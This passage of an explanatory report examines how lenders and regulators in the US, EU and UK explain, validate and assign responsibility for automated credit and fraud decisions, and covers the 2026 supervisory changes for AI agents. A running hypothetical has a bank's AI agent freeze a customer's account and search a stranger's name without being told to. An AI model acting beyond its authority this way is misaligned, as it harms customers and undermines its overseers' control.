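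The case is clearer evidence of a gap in the right to an explanation. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, the law required lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions to the regulator but had no duty to explain them to customers. It also made customers wait six months before they could appeal. Within days of the complaints spreading on Twitter, it reviewed both wives' files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

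The bank then dropped the six-month wait. It also started a programme in which some refused applicants get a list of steps, such as reducing their card debt, and are approved if they complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The report criticised the bank's customer service and transparency but contained no fine or order.

### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

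The CFPB has since rejected part of the legal basis for such an investigation at federal level. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 made three main changes to Regulation B:

- It removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate, rather than those that merely create a negative impression.
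- It restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, and for-profit lenders face further conditions.

The bureau's summary lists no change to adverse action notices. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

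The bureau argues that the changes align the regulation with the statute. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed them, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement. Courts might reject the bureau's interpretation, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear how they will respond.

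A lender that scored applicants by their college's default rate today would still have to disclose that factor if it were a principal reason for a refusal. But the CFPB would no longer treat the factor's unequal effect on Black applicants as a breach of the Act. A state could still bring a case under its own consumer law, as Massachusetts partly did, although the Massachusetts allegation about the default rate also relied on the federal Act.

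### The EU rulings on credit scores

In the EU, a customer's right to an explanation of an automated decision comes mainly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

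In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU decided who owes these duties in SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the lending decisions.

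If the court had accepted that argument, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not refused the loan, and the lender might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

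The ruling makes it harder for a lender and the supplier of a score to blame each other, because the supplier now has to answer to the customer as well as the lender. However, the court did not say exactly how much weight a lender must give a score to be "drawing strongly" on it, so a bank that combines an agency's score with a dozen measures of its own could argue that the ruling does not apply.

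Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025 after the dispute had gone through two Austrian courts, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic, but the company resisted, citing trade secrets.

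The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. Mr Tran, for example, might learn that the lender would have approved him if he had borrowed less than 30% of his card limits and had a credit record three years longer, which would help him much more than being told "credit history".

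Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal them, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. An outside body can therefore examine the method, although the customer may wait years for the result.

### The AI Act's credit-scoring duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will add duties that apply before any customer complains. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

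The developer of a scoring system will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies before putting it on the market. The lender, as the deployer, will have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The lender will also have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants that it uses the system.

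The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

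As adopted, the act exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Its entry on creditworthiness also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Even if Ms Reid lived in the EU, the act would probably not cover the agent that froze her account.

### How much a customer can contest

Whether an explanation helps depends on what the customer wants to argue.

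| The customer's argument | What a US notice gives her | What EU law can add |
|---|---|---|
| The lender has her facts wrong | The factor to check | Access to the data about her |
| The stated reason is not the real one | Nothing to compare it with | Inspection by an authority or court |
| The factor should matter less | The factor, without its weight | An account of how the firm used her data |
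| The lender treats a group unfairly | Almost nothing | Little, unless an authority investigates |
| Someone should reconsider the decision | No right to this under Regulation B | Human review of some fully automated decisions |

A US notice helps a customer most when the refusal is based on a factual mistake. If the stated reason is a missed payment that she in fact made, she knows what to dispute. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which found that 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

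The right to an explanation helps a customer much less if the reason given is wrong. A student whom Earnest refused could not have known that an employee had picked the closest available reason from a menu. The attorney general could find out because she had access to the company's records. The specialists who validate a lender's models might also notice, but only if they test the reasons as well as the predictions.

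Lenders have some good arguments against disclosing more. Exact weights could help competitors copy a model, and applicants might game it, for example by moving their card debt to a relative for a month. But the concern about gaming does not apply equally to every factor. An applicant who pays off her cards because the lender told her to has probably become a safer borrower.

EU customers who are refused a loan by an AI system can sometimes demand that a person review the decision, though experiments on lending decisions give some reason to doubt how much a human reviewer improves such decisions. The review may also come too late for someone who needed the loan to buy a house that month.

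Discrimination is hardest for individual customers to challenge because it shows up only when someone compares many applicants. The entrepreneur on Twitter could compare only his own credit limit with his wife's. New York's regulator needed records from nearly 400,000 people to test his claim, and could obtain them because it supervised the bank.

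## How US bank supervisors check models

New York's regulator investigated the Apple Card only after customers had complained, but bank supervisors also try to catch bad models earlier. They cannot rebuild every model a large bank uses, so they mostly examine how well the bank checks its own. Three federal agencies share this work: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

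For 15 years, the main standard was SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with looser guidance that does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Large banks built their model-checking departments under SR 11-7, so it is still the best guide to how the checks are supposed to work.

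### One fraud model and its inventory entry

Under SR 11-7, a national bank with $80 billion in assets that built a fraud model like the one that scored Ms Reid's account had to add it to a firm-wide inventory of models.

The entry would give the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for building and validating it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. If an input was a score from another model, such as a rating of how suspicious the customer's phone looks, the entry would list that model too.

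Keeping a model inventory is clerical work, but a bank can't check a model it hasn't listed. The inventory also helps with misuse, which the agencies treated as a source of risk alongside errors in the model. Suppose a bank built a model to decide which customers a clerk should phone first. A year later, fraud operations starts using the same score to freeze accounts without a call. The model makes as many mistakes as before, but each one now locks a customer out of her money. Under SR 11-7, the new use needed its own validation. A validator could notice the change by comparing the inventory with what the fraud desk does, but the inventory alone wouldn't show it if fraud operations never updated it.

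### The three parts of validation

Validation begins with checking whether the model's concept is sound. The validator, who should not have built the model or have a stake in its approval, reads the developers' documents and tests their choices. She might find that they trained the model on accounts the bank had closed for fraud. If staff closed some of those accounts on suspicion alone, the model has partly learned to imitate their suspicions.

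She would also change the inputs slightly to see how much the score changes. Suppose she raises an incoming payment from $4,900 to $5,100, changes nothing else, and the score jumps from 0.55 to 0.86. An extra $200 is a poor reason to freeze an account, so the model is probably unstable near that amount. She then changes several inputs together, because some problems appear only with certain combinations of inputs, such as a large payment into a new account.

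The bank continued to monitor the model after putting it into use. This included checking that the data remained accurate, that only approved people could change the code, and that every change was logged. A check like this might have caught the server that Knight Capital's technician missed. The bank also compared the model's scores with those of another model. If the scores differed, either model could be wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks not to take too much comfort from matching scores, which are modest evidence in the model's favour.

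Monitoring also covered overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output. Suppose the model flags 1,089 accounts in a month, of which 90 are fraudulent, as in the earlier example. Clerks review them and release 400, four of which turn out to be fraudulent. Fraud then makes up about 12% of the accounts still flagged, up from about 8%. If this happens month after month, the clerks are using information that the model lacks, perhaps a customer's bill of sale. Under SR 11-7, a pattern like this was a sign that the model needed revision.

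The remaining part was outcomes analysis. Its best-known form is back-testing, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened in a period whose data the developers did not use to build it. Suppose the developers predicted that the model would catch 90 of every 100 fraudulent accounts. If the bank learns of 100 fraudulent accounts, chance alone would usually put the number caught between 84 and 96. If the model flagged only 78, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, and someone has to find out whether the fraudsters have changed their methods.

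The bank has trouble counting the frauds, though, because it learns about those the model missed mainly when a victim or another bank reports them. If another 30 went unreported, the model caught 78 of 130, or 60%, and the back-test overstated the share it caught.

A model can also pass its back-test even though most of the customers it flags are innocent, as long as its developers predicted that. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank does to those customers. SR 11-7 allowed validators to raise this question, but the harms it listed were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, so a customer's nine days without money counted only if they eventually hurt the bank.

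### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. The agencies thought this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

Suppose a validator recommends that a clerk phone every customer before the bank freezes an account. The head of fraud operations replies that the calls would cost $2 million a year and give thieves time to move the money. The validator needs enough skill to show how many freezes are mistakes, a salary that does not depend on the model's launch, and a boss senior enough to win the argument. Under SR 11-7, the bank's risk-control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use and to grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, with deadlines and limits on use.

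The fraud desk is poorly placed to challenge the model it uses. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted that people who use a model rarely question results that benefit them. If the bank judges the desk by how much theft it prevents, the staff have little reason to complain about false alarms.

Examiners can't easily observe how much influence validators have, so the agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change or restrict a model. This is a sensible test because a bank can't easily pass it just by having the right organisation chart. It can still mislead, since a bank with careful developers might have few models that need changing or restricting.

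### Internal audit's check on the validators

Internal audit was supposed to judge whether the people who validated the fraud model had the objectivity, competence and standing to find problems, and the right incentives to report them. It was not supposed to validate the model again. It also had to check that the model inventory was complete and that validations happened on time. Auditors who had done validation work were not supposed to assess the overall system.

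At the invented bank, an auditor could list every program able to freeze an account and compare the list with the inventory. She might find an unregistered version of the fraud model for small businesses. She might also find that 58 of last year's 60 validation reports approved the model without conditions, which could mean that the validators were lax or that the models were good. To find out which, she would have to read a sample of the reports closely enough to spot anything the validators had missed, which takes much the same skills as validation.

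The system seems weakest here. People with those skills are scarce, and an auditor who lacks them can confirm that a report exists, is signed and arrived on time, but not that its conclusion is right. The examiner who reviews the auditor's work may also lack those skills, and has many more models to cover.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 and the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13. The covering letter in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, advances in modelling, and the agencies' wish for each bank to fit its checks to its own size, complexity and risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring,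 and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

**What counts as a model.** The new definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The bank's fraud model still counts. But the bank might also have a rule that freezes any account that receives more than $5,000 from a new payer and sends most of it on within a day. If a manager chose those numbers from experience, the rule probably falls outside the guidance, although it could freeze just as many accounts as the model.

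Such a rule may not have met the old definition either, since it produces an action and not an estimate, but a footnote in SR 11-7 called for a "rigorous control process" for approaches outside the definition. Under the new text, the bank's own governance practices determine the controls for anything the text does not cover. The new text also defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, where SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general. The change might make little difference in practice, but a validator who is worried about wrongly frozen customers has less supervisory text to cite.

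The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), smaller banks typically already have controls suited to their size. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

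A threshold based on assets is easy to apply, and a full validation programme would be a heavy burden for a bank with few staff who understand statistics. But a model that wrongly freezes an account harms a customer of a $12 billion bank as much as a customer of a larger one, and both banks may have bought the same model.

The agencies declared that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who finds that nobody has back-tested a bank's fraud model for three years therefore cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, so the examiner would have to show that the missing tests led to such a violation or practice.

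The footnote cites existing regulations, so the principle was not new. But SR 11-7 contained no such statement, and it ended with an instruction for all banks to confirm that their practices conformed to it. When a validator disagrees with the head of fraud operations, a warning that examiners will object is now less convincing.

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. If a bank gives its fraud alerts to an agent, the guidance therefore covers the model that produces the fraud score but not the agent that reads the score, investigates the customer and freezes the account.

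Several smaller changes also loosened the system:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Allowed if validation is not feasible, with other controls | Also allowed for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | A common industry practice |
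| Staff overrides | Banks should analyse them | No mention |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system, including the validators | Assesses the system where a bank gives it this role |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No mention |

The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing. A bank can keep all of its old system. The change to internal audit is probably the most important one for accountability, because audit was the only part of the bank whose job was to check the validators. A bank can now cut this work without departing from the guidance.

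### Whether general duties cover AI agents

US supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound banking practices without a specific rule on the technology involved. A bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money without limits or records could be engaging in such a practice, even if the guidance on models, SR 26-2, doesn't cover the agent. SR 26-2 leaves banks responsible for choosing suitable controls for the systems it excludes.

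In May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative AI and agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still have to face the risks even if fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thought examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

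There is also a good argument that SR 11-7 suited these systems badly. Back-testing compares a forecast with an outcome, and an agent that searches for a stranger's name and drafts a letter makes no forecast. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying the old framework rigidly to large language models was slowing thoughtful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents, but banks have no agreed standard for a good answer.

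Bowman seemed to see some of the difficulty. She called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

The critics are right that a standard is missing. They are also right that the general duty is hard for examiners to use, even though it applies to agents. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could compare a bank's practice with a written description of good practice. Without one, she has to show that a particular agent is unsafe, which is easier when the agent could lose the bank a lot of money than when it wrongly freezes 300 accounts.

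The agencies' recent policies also make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism in general. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked them to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. She was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but the policies would also affect the supervision of AI agents, where supervisors depend on their general powers.

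### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. Agencies use such requests to collect views and evidence before deciding whether to write rules or guidance. Orrick (2026) reported in May that the OCC had repeated the plan and that the responses might shape what supervisors expect of banks.

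The request had apparently still not appeared by early December 2026, more than seven months after it was promised. The FDIC published its own request on a different subject, its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC's request mentions agents among the emerging technologies and seeks comment on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. The answers may be useful to examiners, but they will not settle how a bank should validate an agent.

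### What examiners have asked banks

Examiners did not wait for new guidance. They had started asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. By October the questions had become more specific. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) describes questions from the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve about:

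- the limits that banks place on AI agents, and the safeguards that stop agents from exceeding their authority;
- how banks monitor and approve what agents do, and whether people remain involved in key decisions;
- whether banks can trace and audit an agent's decisions;
- how banks can shut an autonomous system down;
- whether banks use agents for cyber defence or deploy Chinese-developed technology.

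The report relies on unnamed sources, and all three agencies declined to comment. The questions are sensible, though, and most would apply to the agent that froze Ms Reid's account. If the bank kept good enough records, its answer to the first item would have shown that nobody had told the agent to search for a stranger's name.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had also published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. A bank that claims to use no AI might still have to produce its inventory of software and suppliers and its records of recent changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be using tools that the bank never approved. The approach resembles the old model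 inventory, except that examiners no longer rely on the bank to know which systems belong on it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative AI and agents, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title comes from a recent executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for the same technology. The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to issue a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

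The framework has 16 components, ranging from an agent's permitted uses to internal audit. In it, the OCC (2026) judges risk mainly by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the agent and how closely people supervise it, and less by technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The new definition in SR 26-2 excludes simple rules however many customers they affect, so the framework fills part of that gap.

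Examiners can place each use in one of four illustrative tiers, based on factors such as how easily the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and whether the bank can explain the output.

| Tier | Description or example |
|---|---|
| 1 (critical) | Partly or fully autonomous, with high impact on customers or finances, such as real-time credit decisions |
| 2 (high) | AI-assisted underwriting, or messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative |
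| 4 (low) | Tools under full human control, with no exposure of sensitive data |

The examples for tiers 1 and 2 come from Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* also lists systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses. Releasing a hold by mistake loses money, often the bank's. An agent that places holds on its own would probably also belong in one of the top two tiers, given the factors examiners consider, since a mistaken hold hurts the customer.

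Some components of the OCC's framework deal with problems that SR 11-7 barely touched. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that a single validation may be inadequate for a system that gives different answers to the same question or changes when its supplier updates it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for misbehaving agents among the framework's themes. After a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that it has put things right. This would help the 300 customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen more than a better back-test would.

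The framework has limited force because it creates no new requirements and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that the wording is mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner can ask about a missing kill switch, but can require the bank to add one only under an existing law or the general duty to avoid unsafe practices. The framework also covers only institutions that the OCC supervises. Banks that buy their agents from a supplier face separate expectations, which are also unsettled. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that the proposed guidance was still open for comment in November.

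### Who checks the supervisors

According to the American Banker commentary, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. If examiners treated guidance as binding, supervisors could impose duties on banks without giving Congress the chance to overturn them.

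The GAO's ruling does constrain supervisors, but mostly those who demand too much. It does not show whether examiners understood the models they examined, or whether they missed the same faults as the bank's own validators. Outsiders have little way to judge this because US supervisors generally keep their examination findings confidential. Members of Congress can ask questions, as a parliamentary committee does in Britain, but a letter from one senator does not require an agency to change its policy.

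Supervisors have also begun to use AI in their own work. The OCC prepared its November framework with AI assistance and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote does not name the person.

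## Naming one responsible person in UK financial firms

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks to make a named executive responsible for each major area of their work. If a bank breaks the rules in one of those areas and the executive did too little to prevent it, regulators can fine or ban the executive. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry.

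The Treasury and the regulators have chosen to apply existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, to AI instead of writing new ones. An executive may therefore have to answer for a system that nobody at the bank can fully explain.

### Approval, responsibilities and proof

To appoint a senior manager, a bank must apply to the regulators, who decide whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound enough for the role. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. The bank must update this statement when the job changes significantly.

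Regulators also require each bank to allocate certain responsibilities to someone. One is compliance with the outsourcing rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), according to a Bank of England news release. Executives whose area fits none of the standard titles can hold a catch-all role called "Other Overall Responsibility".

The certification part of the regime applies to less senior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm itself certifies each year that they are fit for their jobs. At Ms Reid's bank, the head of fraud operations would probably need a certificate, while the chief operating officer would need the regulators' approval.

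Regulators can penalise a senior manager in three ways under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. They can prove that the manager broke a conduct rule, such as the duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complies with regulation. They can prove that the manager was knowingly involved in the firm's breach. Or they can use the "duty of responsibility", which requires proof that:

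- the firm broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which it happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

On the last point, Parliament originally put the burden on managers to show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that plan before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove all three points.

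A single wrongly frozen account probably breaks no rule, in which case no senior manager is liable for it. If an AI agent locked out 300 honest customers because nobody was reviewing its freezes, the FCA might find a breach of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. The FCA would then identify the manager whose statement of responsibilities covered the agent and examine what that person did before the launch and after the first complaints. A manager who took sensible precautions should avoid a penalty, even if customers were still harmed.

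### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The best illustration of "reasonable steps" in technology is the TSB case, which did not involve AI. TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds's IT systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which bid for TSB in 2015, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would design, build and run this platform with help from subcontractors.

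Carlos Abarca became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015, having previously run one of the SABIS companies. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* to Abarca (2023), he was in charge of designing and managing the migration and of TSB's relationship with SABIS. He also owned the risk, listed in the bank's register, that the migration would cause "operational instability".

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* (2023).

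There had been warning signs, including problems with each of the few services TSB moved early. Abarca was instrumental in postponing the main migration, originally planned for November 2017. The new plan emphasised testing, but the work soon fell behind, and TSB departed from parts of the testing plan to stay on schedule. Eight weeks before the migration, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS's system for managing its own suppliers was complete and followed TSB's policy, according to a passage of the notice quoted by The Stack.

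On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to confirmations that SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from its most important subcontractors. The PRA found that these assurances were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation", and that the subcontractors had attached caveats.

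Abarca covered the letter in one paragraph of the memo recommending that TSB go ahead. He wrote that he was satisfied the bank could rely on it, but did not explain why. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on SABIS's assurances. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically examined its subcontractors' confirmations, or ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early launches went badly. The subcontractors' contracts followed the PRA's rules, but that was not enough.

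The PRA required Abarca to test the supplier's assurances in proportion to the risk. Its case against him did not depend on whether he could have found the direct causes of the failure, which were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. That limit is as important for AI as the requirement itself. The PRA judged that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, a standard that leaves room for careful executives to make different choices.

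Five years after the failure, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he settled early. The PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, and the bank had paid customers £32.7 million. O'Connor, writing for the legal publisher i-law, called the penalty against Abarca a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual under the regime. The case is a useful guide to how the PRA interprets reasonable steps, but it is a weak precedent because Abarca settled and no tribunal tested that interpretation.

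Suppose the supplier of Ms Reid's fraud agent writes that it "expects" the agent to treat all groups of customers consistently, that the last tests will finish next week, and that the company behind the underlying language model has given its own assurances. An executive who forwards this to the board with a sentence of approval repeats Abarca's mistake. The executive could ask for the test results, read the caveats and find out who checked the model company's claims without knowing how a language model works.

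### Which manager answers for AI

Abarca's responsibilities were unusually clear because TSB was running one big project with one leader. AI is spread across a bank. The agent that froze Ms Reid's account is part of the bank's technology, its money-laundering controls and its customer service, and a different senior manager may run each of these.

In 2022 the regulators asked for views on three ways to handle responsibility for AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* lists them as a new prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, and guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. The regulators have since maintained that they do not need a dedicated senior manager role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall in practice on the chief operations role, which normally covers technology.

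In the Bank and FCA's 2024 survey, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). But most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. That can work if each has a distinct part, such as the technology, the decision to freeze or the treatment of customers, but it is risky if they are all simply accountable for "AI".

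Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes how firms also spread knowledge of their AI systems and access to the data among separate departments. The executive named as responsible may therefore lack the information. For example, a chief operating officer may know how often the agent is offline, while only the complaints team knows how many customers say it was wrong.

### The Treasury Committee's request

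On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. Its inquiry received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. The committee concluded that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA were "not doing enough" and that their approach left customers and the wider system at risk of serious damage, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

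The committee asked the FCA to publish, by the end of 2026, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, who is accountable when AI causes harm, and how much assurance regulators expect senior managers to have. A week later, Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts were also calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures.

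The committee published the official replies on 16 April, and Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises them. The Treasury answered that existing rules already require firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI. The Bank pointed to its 2023 principles on model risk, which it wrote to cover features of AI models. Those principles expect the banks they cover to name a senior manager for their whole system of model checks, so part of the responsibility for AI at those banks already falls to a named person. The FCA cited a review it had commissioned in January and its 2024 *AI Update*, which explains how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to AI.

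The FCA also promised to publish examples of good and poor practice. This was less than the committee had asked for, because examples can show what some firms did well without establishing how much a firm needs to do.

### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director of the FCA, published the Mills Review on 6 July 2026. He examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and concluded that the regulatory framework remained fit for purpose. The senior managers regime would stay as it was, though in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

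Firms had asked the review for such clarification. TheCityUK, an industry body, wanted targeted clarity on the regime, particularly where a firm depends on a long supply chain and technology companies that the FCA does not regulate. Some of its members wanted non-binding examples based on scenarios, while others thought the FCA should clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

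Mondaq's *The Mills Review* sets out the review's scale of autonomy, which may be the most useful part of the review for this purpose. The fraud desk examples are invented.

| Level | The person's role | On a fraud desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, with AI helping on request | A clerk asks for a summary of Ms Reid's payments |
| 2 | Collaborator, planning and acting with the AI | The clerk and the system investigate the alert together |
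| 3 | Consultant, giving guidance while the AI leads | The system investigates and asks the clerk about the customer |
| 4 | Approver, signing off key steps | The system prepares a freeze and the clerk approves it |
| 5 | Observer, monitoring what the AI does | The system freezes the account and logs the action |

At level 1, a senior manager mostly needs to know that the clerks are competent. At level 5, the agent's mistakes reach customers before anyone sees them, so the manager needs much stronger evidence from testing, tight limits on what the agent can do and a reliable way to stop it. The FCA has left firms to judge which checks are proportionate at each level, rather than setting a minimum.

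### What the FCA found in October

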